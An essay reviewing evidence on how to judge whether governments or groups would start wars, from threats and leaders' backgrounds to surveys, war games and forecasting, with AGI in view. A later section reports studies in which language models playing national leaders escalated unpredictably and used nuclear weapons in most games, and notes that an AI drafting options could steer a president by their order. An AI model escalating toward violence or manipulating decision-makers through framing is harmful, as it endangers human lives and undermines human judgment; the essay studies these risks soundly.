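A statement is evidence of an aim only if those who have the aim make it more often than those who don't. Suppose 2% of governments in a certain kind of dispute will attack, and 60% of those threaten force beforehand, as do 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such governments, 20 will attack, and 12 of these threaten force first. Of the 980 that won't attack, 98 also threaten force. So 12 of the 110 governments that threaten force will attack, or about 11%.

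Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(attack | threat) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11

The threat raises the risk of an attack more than fivefold, but eight out of nine governments that make it never attack. If a government makes no threat, the risk falls only from 2% to 0.9%.

The result depends on the ratio of 60 to 10. If peaceful governments threatened force as often as aggressive ones, a threat would leave the estimate at 2%. Denials are almost that uninformative. If, say, 95% of governments that plan to attack deny it, and 99% of those that don't plan to attack also deny it, a denial lowers the estimate only to 1.9%. A refusal to give the usual denial would raise it to about 9%.

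A repeated threat adds little evidence, because a government that has made a threat once tends to repeat it whether or not it is serious. Counting the second threat as fresh evidence, with the same six-to-one ratio, would wrongly raise the estimate to 42%.

These percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would need to count the threats that were carried out, the threats that were not, and the attacks that came without warning.

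### Threats between governments

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something, such as a border or a policy, and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats made during a war and threats against militant groups. The target complied in full in 87 cases (41%). In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) counted a threat as successful only if the target complied in full without the challenger using force, and found that a little over 30% succeeded. So in roughly a quarter of the cases of full compliance, the challenger had used some force.

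Compliance shows that the target took a threat seriously, but not that the challenger would have carried it out. Sechser recorded whether the challenger used force in each case, but his article gives no total. Among his cases, the United States went to war after Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and after the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, but it did not attack North Korea for refusing to release the crew of the USS Pueblo, a spy ship captured in 1968.

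Sechser deliberately included threats that now look insincere, because the target often could not tell at the time. Some governments make threats hoping the target will give in, with no plan to fight if it doesn't. Others have already decided to fight and want the target to refuse so that they have a pretext, as Austria-Hungary did when it sent Serbia an ultimatum in 1914. A threat can therefore overstate or understate a government's willingness to fight.

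Targets gave in to half of the threats that came with a mobilisation or another show of force, but to only one in eight of the rest. The usual explanation is that moving an army is expensive, so a bluffer is less likely to do it. However, challengers that outspent their targets on defence succeeded less often (36%) than those that did not (60%). Sechser has suggested that giving in to a strong state damages a target's reputation more, so the target has more reason to resist. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford study of American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, did not find that costlier signals consistently work better.

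Sechser and Fuhrmann found that governments with nuclear weapons were only slightly more likely than others to back their threats with a show of force (78% of the time, compared with 74%). Their threats succeeded less often (20% of the time, compared with 32%). This is mildly reassuring about AGI, since having the most destructive weapon ever made did not visibly embolden governments in these disputes. But Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory or rescuing hostages, and AGI might help with both.

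Some of the worst attacks came without any demand, including North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950 and Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973. Sechser compared a widely used list of 435 international crises between 1918 and 2001 with his own data on threats. Even with generous matching rules, he could match only 117 of the crises (27%) to a threat. A government planning a surprise attack has good reason not to announce it, so the absence of threats over AGI would be only weak evidence that no attack was coming.

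### Which signals leaders believe

Bargaining theorists advise leaders to ignore "cheap talk", which a liar can produce as easily as an honest person, and to watch for acts that require sacrifice, such as building up an army, invading a neighbour or accepting a treaty that limits weapons. Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined whether leaders and intelligence services follow this advice when they judge an adversary's long-term aims. She read more than 30,000 documents on three cases: how Britain saw Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration saw the Soviet Union, and how the Reagan administration saw it in his second term.

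She found that intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's military strength, which they had the staff and habits to measure. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions of people they had met. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she contends that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Hitler broke his word within six months by occupying Prague.

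Costly acts can also be hard to interpret. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting its long-range nuclear forces, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo expects people who already distrust an adversary to dismiss a reassuring act as a trick or a response to economic trouble, and others to accept it as sincere. In the Bayes example, such observers would disagree about the 60% and the 10% as well as the starting 2%, so new evidence may not bring them closer together.

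Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who judged the adversary correctly, so her study doesn't show which signals predict war. It does suggest a problem with AGI, though, because intelligence services can't count AI as they count missiles, and leaders may therefore rely even more on their impressions of each other.

### Putin and bin Laden

In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people whom outsiders had divided. He wrote that "true sovereignty of Ukraine is possible only in partnership with Russia", but he did not say he would invade. That winter Russia gathered more than 100,000 soldiers near Ukraine. In January 2022 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters Russia had no plan to attack. In mid-February the defence ministry announced that some troops were returning to base, but Russia invaded on February 24.

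Governments often claim land or kinship across a border without fighting for it. Ireland's constitution claimed Northern Ireland from 1937 to 1999, and Ireland never attacked. Putin's essay, which in hindsight looks like a declaration of intent, deserved more weight than such a claim because Russia had already seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Russia's denials deserved almost no weight, because nearly every government accused of planning an invasion denies it and Putin had a record of false denials. In March 2014 he said that the armed men taking over Crimea were local self-defence forces, and a month later he admitted that Russian soldiers had been there.

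The troops were better evidence, but intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether Putin would invade. American and British intelligence concluded that he would. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, explained afterwards that French intelligence doubted it because Russia would suffer enormous losses in conquering Ukraine. The French analysts were right about the losses but underestimated what Putin was willing to accept.

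Osama bin Laden made two declarations in 1998 with different results. In February he and several allies announced that killing Americans, including civilians, was a duty for every Muslim. In August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, and three years later it carried out the September 11 attacks. In December 1998 he told an interviewer for Time that acquiring unconventional weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty, but he never carried out an attack with one. In November 2001 he told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but no evidence has supported this claim.

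He probably did want the weapons he spoke of in December, just as he meant what he said in February. But killing Americans required only explosives and volunteers, which he had, while getting the weapons required scientists, materials and years of funding that he preferred to spend elsewhere. A declared aim can be real and still mislead about what the speaker will do next. If AGI made such weapons as easy to get as explosives, more speakers might act on declarations like the one in December.

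### People who threaten and people who attack

Police and psychologists who assess threats from individuals have learned to distinguish people who make threats from people who pose them. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil (1999) studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Park Dietz and colleagues (1991) studied people who wrote disturbing letters to members of Congress and found that those who made threats were less likely than the others to go and find the politician.

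Attackers often tell other people about their plans, which specialists call "leakage". The US Secret Service and Department of Education (2002) examined 37 school attacks and found that only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, but in 81% of cases someone else knew that the attacker was considering an attack. Paul Gill and colleagues (2014) studied 119 terrorists who acted alone and found that 64% had told family or friends about their intention.

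These studies begin with people who attacked, so they show how often attackers leak their intentions, but not how often other people say the same things and don't attack. In the Bayes example, they would supply the 60% but not the 10%. Many angry teenagers talk about violence, so the missing figure may be large. Even so, a remark to a friend is usually better evidence than a public threat, because the speaker has less to gain from frightening anyone.

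If someone used a company's AGI to plan an attack, the company might have the same sort of evidence that friends and family have now, along with many more conversations from people who would never act.

### What leaders did before they took power

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, looked for a link between a leader's early life and the conflicts that leader later started. They recorded the backgrounds of the world's leaders from 1875 to 2004 and compared them with data up to 2001 on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

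| Leader's background | Share of years in which the leader started a dispute |
|---|---|
| No military service | 14% |
| Combat | 22% |
| Military service without combat | 24% |
| Former rebel | 22% |
| Former rebel on the losing side | 36% |

These raw figures partly reflect the countries the leaders governed. Horowitz and Stam therefore adjusted for each state's power, political system and recent disputes, among other things. After these adjustments, combat veterans were no more likely to start a dispute than leaders who had never served. Military service without combat still raised the odds by about 46%, and a rebel past by about 62%. If a leader who had never served had a 14% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, a similar leader who had served without seeing combat would have about a 19% chance.

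Military service without combat nearly doubled the odds of a leader starting a full-scale war, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20% increase to a tripling. War is rare, so even a doubling might only raise a leader's yearly chance of starting one from 1% to about 2%. The proposed explanation is that these leaders know how armies use force but have never faced death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who led Germany into the First World War, is an example.

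The effect on disputes was much stronger in highly autocratic states, where fewer people can restrain the leader. In those states, leaders who were combat veterans were also more prone to start disputes. If AGI let leaders elsewhere act without the consent of officers and officials, those leaders' personal histories might matter more too.

A leader's military background may not itself cause war, since countries that expect trouble may choose soldiers to lead them. Horowitz and Stam tried to adjust for this, but they could not assign leaders to countries at random. Their data on disputes also include incidents as small as airspace violations and shots between border guards, which a head of state may know nothing about. In a later post for Cambridge University Press, the researchers acknowledged that such findings "are not perfect predictors of future behavior". Jimmy Carter had the background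 they found most likely to lead to war, military service without combat, but he started no war. Trump never served and Netanyahu fought as a commando, so neither had that background, yet together they attacked Iran.

The pattern among militant leaders is different. CREST, a British centre for security research, reports that groups whose leaders have combat experience are predicted to carry out more than twice as many attacks in a year, and cause more than three times as many deaths, as groups whose leaders do not. Groups whose leaders had formal military training killed fewer people than expected. But leaders who have fought may be better at organising attacks, so the finding on combat experience may reflect capability more than willingness.

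### Malevolent leaders

Some people worry more about a leader's character than their career. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that leaders with highly malevolent personalities could do exceptional harm with advanced AI. They define malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the "Dark Tetrad": manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

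Althaus and Baumann argue that people with these traits tend to want power and may be good at getting it, so they could be more common among leaders than in the population. Such leaders would be more willing to take risks, make threats and reject compromise. In a race to build AGI, they might ignore warning signs, and a conflict would be more likely to escalate. Althaus and Baumann also imagine a dictator using AGI to rule the world permanently. They cite a finding that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, although there have been too few presidents to conclude much from this.

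Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may see cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who did not. They also acknowledge that extremist ideologies and unstable politics may explain the disasters better than personality does. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to risks such as war "fairly weak" and say they are only somewhat confident in the connection.

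Their list of malevolent dictators also includes Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, François Duvalier of Haiti and Kim Jong-il of North Korea, who brutalised their own people but started no wars with other countries. Stalin attacked Finland but took care to avoid a war with the United States. A leader's willingness to kill people at home is therefore an unreliable sign that he is willing to start a war abroad, perhaps because other countries, unlike prisoners, can retaliate.

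Malevolence is also hard to measure in time. Althaus and Baumann want tests that people can't cheat, but a manipulative politician would be the hardest person to test, and rivals could use the label "malevolent" to discredit one another. Their argument is more persuasive as a reason to limit what any one person can do with AGI than as a way to predict who will misuse it.

### What governments say about AI

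In 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. The same year, China announced that it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

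These statements are very easy to make or abandon. A government planning a war would make them, but so would one that wanted votes, investment or a bigger research budget. They are therefore very weak evidence that a government would fight over AI. They may still do harm if a rival takes them literally and considers a preventive war.

Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons are more specific. The United States, Britain and France made one in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government caught breaking such a promise would alarm its rivals and probably its own public. But outsiders can't inspect the software in a nuclear command system, so the chance of getting caught is low. A leader can also order a nuclear attack in person without breaking the promise, because it only restricts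 how a government launches an attack.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 are vaguer and do not quite match. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

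Either government could break an agreement like this with few consequences, since each could say that it had agreed to something else. Either could also easily keep the agreement in form only. For example, the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced was still taking part in a military decision.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The promise to share alerts is riskier to break, because other signatories might discover a hidden incident. The words "where appropriate" make the testing promise easy to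 escape, and the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, signed it, so its promises don't apply to them. Refusing to sign is weak evidence of bad intentions, since a government may simply dislike outside rules.

Anthropic lost government business by refusing to drop its restrictions for the Pentagon, so the refusal is stronger evidence of what it is willing to do than its signature in Paris. The refusal may also have won the company admirers and customers, so it is uncertain whether it lost overall. No government has made a comparable sacrifice to show that it would not use AI to start a war. A convincing sacrifice would probably involve letting rivals inspect the government's military AI, which would also show them its weaknesses. A signature alone would not be enough. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that had no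 system of inspections and broke it with a secret biological programme.

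## Experiments, surveys and war games on willingness

Researchers use invented crises to study how a different weapon or a weaker enemy might change a government's decision, because they can't rerun real ones. In a survey experiment, they give many people the same story, change one fact for some of them at random, and compare the answers. In a war game, players act as leaders and have to deal with the results of their earlier moves. Both methods measure choices more directly than speeches do, but no lives depend on those choices.

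Most of this research is about nuclear weapons. It is relevant to AGI mainly because it shows how readily people accept mass killing when a powerful weapon offers an advantage.

### Nuclear strikes in invented wars

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. Respondents read that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either nuclear or conventional missiles. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39% when the conventional missiles had a 70% chance of success, and to about half when they had a 45% chance.

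The researchers concluded that most Americans judge nuclear weapons by their usefulness. People who opposed using them mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow in attacking the United States or its allies. That fear would restrain the use of AGI less, since armies already use AI and have no record of abstaining from it.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented a choice involving many more deaths. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to take Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*, 780 adults took part, and majorities approved of all three bombings tested: a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, one killing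 2 million, and a conventional attack killing 100,000.

Some people would approve of a nuclear strike that they would not choose themselves. In *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017), Sagan said that 60% of respondents would approve of killing 2 million Iranians. But 52.3% said they would rather continue the ground war, so at least one respondent in nine approved of a strike they would not have chosen. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* likewise reports that solid majorities would support the president's decision even if they would have preferred something else. A president who wanted to strike would need only this weaker support.

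A later experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), used the same kind of story with 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 but varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the story left out American deaths to 50% when the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers. Support for a strike killing 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, which in the version with 2 million deaths meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

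These figures are lower than the 2015 ones. Nearly 48% of the earlier sample preferred killing 2 million people to losing 20,000 soldiers, while 36% of the later sample preferred it to losing 40,000. The decline may not be real, because the earlier sample was nationally representative and the later one consisted of paid online volunteers, with about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The 2024 respondents answered eight questions about punishment, on matters such as the death penalty, belief in hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. Those with the most punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the least punitive. These attitudes also explained most of the gap between the parties. Among the most punitive respondents, 46.7% of Democrats and 46.9% of Republicans supported the smaller strike. Lebow found that revenge motivated many wars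 between states, and ordinary citizens seem to reason similarly.

The available options also affected people's answers. The researchers first asked each person to choose between the ground war and one nuclear strike, then asked again with both strikes available.

| First strike offered | Question | Ground war | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing 100,000 | First | 68.4% | 31.6% | Not offered |
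| Killing 100,000 | Second | 67.8% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| Killing 2 million | First | 72.4% | Not offered | 27.6% |
| Killing 2 million | Second | 60.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

People who first considered killing 2 million found killing 100,000 more acceptable, and 169 of them switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One called it "kind of like a bargain". People who started with the smaller strike hardly changed their overall support for nuclear use. An AI system that drafted options for a president could therefore make a strike more likely through the order it listed them in, without recommending anything.

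Americans seem much less willing to use nuclear weapons when surveys ask different questions. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. If the same people had also answered Sagan and Valentino's question, at least 43% would have approved of an attack they thought the law should forbid. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that support fell when they reminded people of the rules against targeting civilians. Many respondents seem to hold both views, and the wording of the question affects which one they express.

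Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, compared them with British, French and Israeli citizens. In each country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they would work better than conventional ones. Support fell as expected civilian deaths rose. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, 37% to 54% supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, and respondents might have been more cautious if the enemy could have retaliated.

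### What public approval implies about leaders

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons during a war. Their results support this, but a lack of public opposition doesn't give a president a reason to use them. Although 85% of Americans approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Truman never used nuclear weapons again.

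Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, asked ordinary Americans and US military officers and strategists parallel questions, and found the officers and strategists significantly less willing to support nuclear use. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the professionals. Surveys of the public therefore probably overstate how willing a president's military advisers would be to support nuclear use, although a president may have no more expertise than the average voter.

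Officials may still respond to what voters want. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog tested this in *Atomic Responsiveness*, a November 2025 article. They asked 420 American and 406 British government employees, and 103 members of the British parliament, to imagine that they were national security advisers. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of their country's troops with missiles and nerve agents. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it.

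Among the American employees, 34% said they would probably advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it, compared with 57% when the public favoured it. The figure rose from 26% to 42% among the British employees and from 19% to 35% among the parliamentarians, although the parliamentary sample was too small to rule out chance. Public opinion had a smaller effect, of 9 to 11 points, when the scenario involved responding to a North Korean nuclear attack. Most of the employees were presumably far from any real decision about nuclear weapons. But if real advisers respond in the same way, public approval would change the advice a president receives as well as leave him free to act.

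All of these scenarios begin with a provocation, such as a terrorist laboratory or an attack by Iran, so they measure willingness to escalate a war or strike a dangerous enemy. People who would use a terrible weapon to finish a war that someone else began might refuse to start one, so nobody can use these scenarios to estimate how often people would start wars.

### Military AI and the soldiers it would spare

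Surveys on military AI have mostly covered autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each one. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz ran two experiments with Americans, whom earlier polls had found largely opposed to such weapons. Participants were much more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or militant groups were doing so, and of using them if this would protect American troops.

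Few people want their country to be the only one without a new weapon, so a government could probably win support for military AGI by pointing to a rival's programme. That support would not necessarily make the public more willing to go to war. Horowitz did not ask whether people would support attacking another country because their own had better machines.

The Iran experiments suggest that AGI could make the public more willing to enter a war but less willing to support a massacre to end it. If machines did most of the fighting on the ground, a president could no longer justify a nuclear strike as a way to save tens of thousands of soldiers. Support for a strike might then fall towards the roughly 14% who favoured one when the story did not mention American deaths. But a war that risked few soldiers would be easier to start, as the bargaining model implies.

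### People who say they want destruction

Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux tried to measure how many people want destruction for its own sake. In surveys first reported in 2018, they asked people in the United States and Denmark whether they agreed with statements about wrecking the existing order. About 24% agreed that society should be "burned to the ground". About 40% agreed that, when they thought about political and social institutions, they could not help thinking "just let them all burn".

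The researchers call this attitude a "need for chaos" and think it arises when people who crave status feel that society has shut them out. In a later study of Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, Arceneaux and colleagues separated people who wanted to tear society down and rebuild it from people who seemed to enjoy destruction itself. The distinction matters for AGI because someone who hopes to rebuild society needs part of it to remain.

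Petersen and his colleagues linked this attitude most clearly to a willingness to share hostile political rumours online, which takes a few seconds and carries little risk. A quarter of American adults would be more than 60 million people, but Binder found only 12 people who had each killed five or more others with unconventional weapons while acting alone. Lack of skill explains some of this difference, but arson takes little skill, and very few of the people who agree that society should burn attempt it.

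When an attitude is rare, careless answers can also outnumber sincere ones. Suppose one person in 1,000 wants to destroy society, and 4% of respondents choose "agree" or "disagree" at random. In a survey of 100,000 people, about 100 would agree sincerely and 2,000 by accident, so at least 95% of those who agreed would not mean it. Sean Westwood and colleagues found in 2022 that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates of American support for political violence. The need-for-chaos surveys can help explain who is drawn to destructive talk, but we can't use them to estimate how many people would start a war with AGI.

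Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) also surveyed people much closer to an armed conflict. They presented possible peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students, roughly half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each deal required people to give up something many of them considered sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Among people who held these things sacred, adding money to the deal increased support for violence against it. Support for violence fell if the deal instead included a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

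This complicates Fearon's argument that states can usually settle a dispute over something indivisible by paying each other, because some people take the payment as an insult. AGI might make a country rich enough to offer huge sums for peace, but the offers could make some of its enemies more willing to fight. However, most of the participants were ordinary members of their communities, and supporting violence in an interview is much easier than organising it.

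### War games with human players

Reid Pauly's *Would US Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) uses declassified records of 26 war games that American officials and military officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. When the enemy did have them, players often mentioned the risk of retaliation. They also worried about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent. Most did not raise moral objections.

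Pauly's players were more cautious than the public in the Iran surveys, which fits Logan's findings. They also had to discuss their choices with colleagues, and an official who argued for a nuclear strike might have worried what the others would think. The same pressure exists in a real cabinet, at least while its members are free to disagree. But the games come from one government during part of the Cold War, so they show little about how a dictator's advisers would behave.

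Senior officials sometimes choose to use nuclear weapons in war games. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes two exercises in the Obama administration in which Russia invaded a Baltic country and fired a small nuclear weapon at NATO forces. A group of deputies decided to respond with conventional forces. A month later, their bosses considered the same crisis and chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. Both groups worked for the same president and had the same facts, so a single game is very weak evidence of what a government would do, even when the players are the people who would advise the president in a real crisis.

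In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied how a new technology affects such choices by running the same game many times, with 580 players in all. Teams managed a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they could break into the enemy's nuclear command network, some that their own network had a weakness, some both and some neither. The researchers could then compare how teams with different cyber capabilities handled the same crisis.

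A weakness in their own network did not push teams into using nuclear weapons before they lost control of them, but it did encourage some to delegate launch authority in advance or automate the decision. Teams that were confident they could disable the enemy's network posed a greater danger, because they were more inclined to attack the enemy's nuclear forces with other weapons. This fits Fearon's argument about hidden intruders in military networks. It also suggests that an AGI that assured leaders a cyberattack would work could be more dangerous than one that left them in doubt.

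Games about AGI itself are less rigorous. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The organisers saw races between the teams become destabilising, and theft and hacking become central to the competition. They also saw players reach international agreements, which often proved fragile. These patterns are broadly what the commitment problem predicts. But the lessons come from the organisers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the game's designers had decided beforehand how fast AI would improve and what it would do.

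### Language models in the role of leaders

Language models can play through a crisis hundreds of times at little cost, so researchers have started using them in place of people. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models of that period, having copies of each one run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each country's options ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and built up arms even in scenarios that began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual safety training. AI has changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

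*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, working in teams, and OpenAI models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and the instructions. When a model wrote out a discussion among imaginary advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the advisers were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the outcome.

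That last result is a serious problem for using these simulations to study willingness. Horowitz and Stam found that a leader's background affected how often he started disputes, and the Iran surveys found large differences between punitive and forgiving people. A simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths behave alike cannot help us work out which leaders would start a war.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Newspapers focused on this figure, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports less exactly as models reaching "for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No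 model ever surrendered or gave the enemy what it wanted, although some reduced their violence when they were losing.

The study measured how three models behaved when instructed to lead an imaginary country, so the 95% is not the chance that a real crisis would go nuclear. The 21 games were also far from independent, because Payne designed all the starting confrontations and the three models were trained on similar books, articles and fiction about nuclear strategy. Real governments have come through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. The study bears on human willingness only if leaders hand a decision to such a model or follow its advice.

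AI Frontiers argues that leaders would do neither, because politicians trust their own judgment too much to follow contrary advice from a machine, and authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share their most important power. A US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping people involved in nuclear decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for making nuclear decisions. Trump overrode his intelligence officials on Iran, and there is no obvious reason to think he would have deferred to an AI system.

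This is convincing about a leader who disagrees with the AI, but less reassuring about one who already leans towards war and receives a confident plan that supports his view. Experiments also show that people differ in how much they rely on machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and those who knew the most were more balanced. Many leaders are probably in the middle group, but a mistake in the survey had no consequences, and a president would have staff to question the advice.

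### From low stakes to high ones

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that nuclear surveys rely on fictitious stories without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment that used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents would judge a real candidate in a bitter campaign. In *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin go further and argue that recent research on why states do not use nuclear weapons rests on a flawed theory, which limits what anyone can learn from it about the future.

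Surveys can predict real behaviour in some settings. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) compared survey answers with secret referendums in which Swiss towns had voted on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. The results from the best survey design came very close to the actual votes. But survey respondents and referendum voters were doing nearly the same thing, judging a stranger from a short description. No survey comes close to reproducing a president's decision on war, which involves weeks of meetings, angry allies and concern about a place in history.

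It is unclear whether low stakes make people sound more or less willing to use force than they would be in a real crisis. Sagan and Valentino call their survey a conservative test because it could not recreate the anger and urgency of 1945. Public opinion about Hiroshima supports them, since 46% of Americans called the bombings the right thing to do in 2015, far fewer than had approved at the time. But a real crisis can also make people more cautious. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, the share of Americans with military training who thought the president alone should control nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points during a bombing campaign against Iran.

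Survey respondents can also think for as long as they like, while a president warned of incoming missiles may have 15 to 30 minutes, or less than ten if the missiles can manoeuvre around sensors. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first few days, and officials dropped them once they had time to argue. Experiments without a deadline may therefore fail to measure leaders' willingness to attack when it is highest.

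The United States fought the 2026 war with Iran mainly from the air, so no president faced the choice described in the surveys, between a nuclear strike and losing 20,000 soldiers in a ground advance on Tehran. The war therefore did not test the surveys' results.

In one well-documented case, real leaders rehearsed a decision and then made it. In September 1964, senior American officials played a war game called SIGMA II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give in. Within six months, the United States had begun a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, which some of the officials who had played the game supported.

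## Turning the evidence into a probability

Surveys and war games show what makes people readier to attack, but not how likely a government or militant group is to use AGI to start a war in a given year. Nobody has done so yet, so there is no past rate to go by. Statisticians can still estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and nuclear weapons are a useful case for trying their methods.

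### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Governments went 81 years, from 1946 to 2026, without using a nuclear weapon in war, but the yearly chance of their using one could still be above zero.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. If something happened in s of the past n years, the chance that it happens next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here s is 0 and n is 81, so the chance is 1/83, or about 1.2%. Over the next ten years, it is 10/92, or about 11%. This is slightly less than ten times the one-year chance because each year without the event lowers the estimate for the next.

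Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is a strange assumption about nuclear war. Another common starting assumption puts more weight on very low and very high chances, and gives a yearly chance of 0.6% from the same record. The 81-year record is too short to show which assumption is better.

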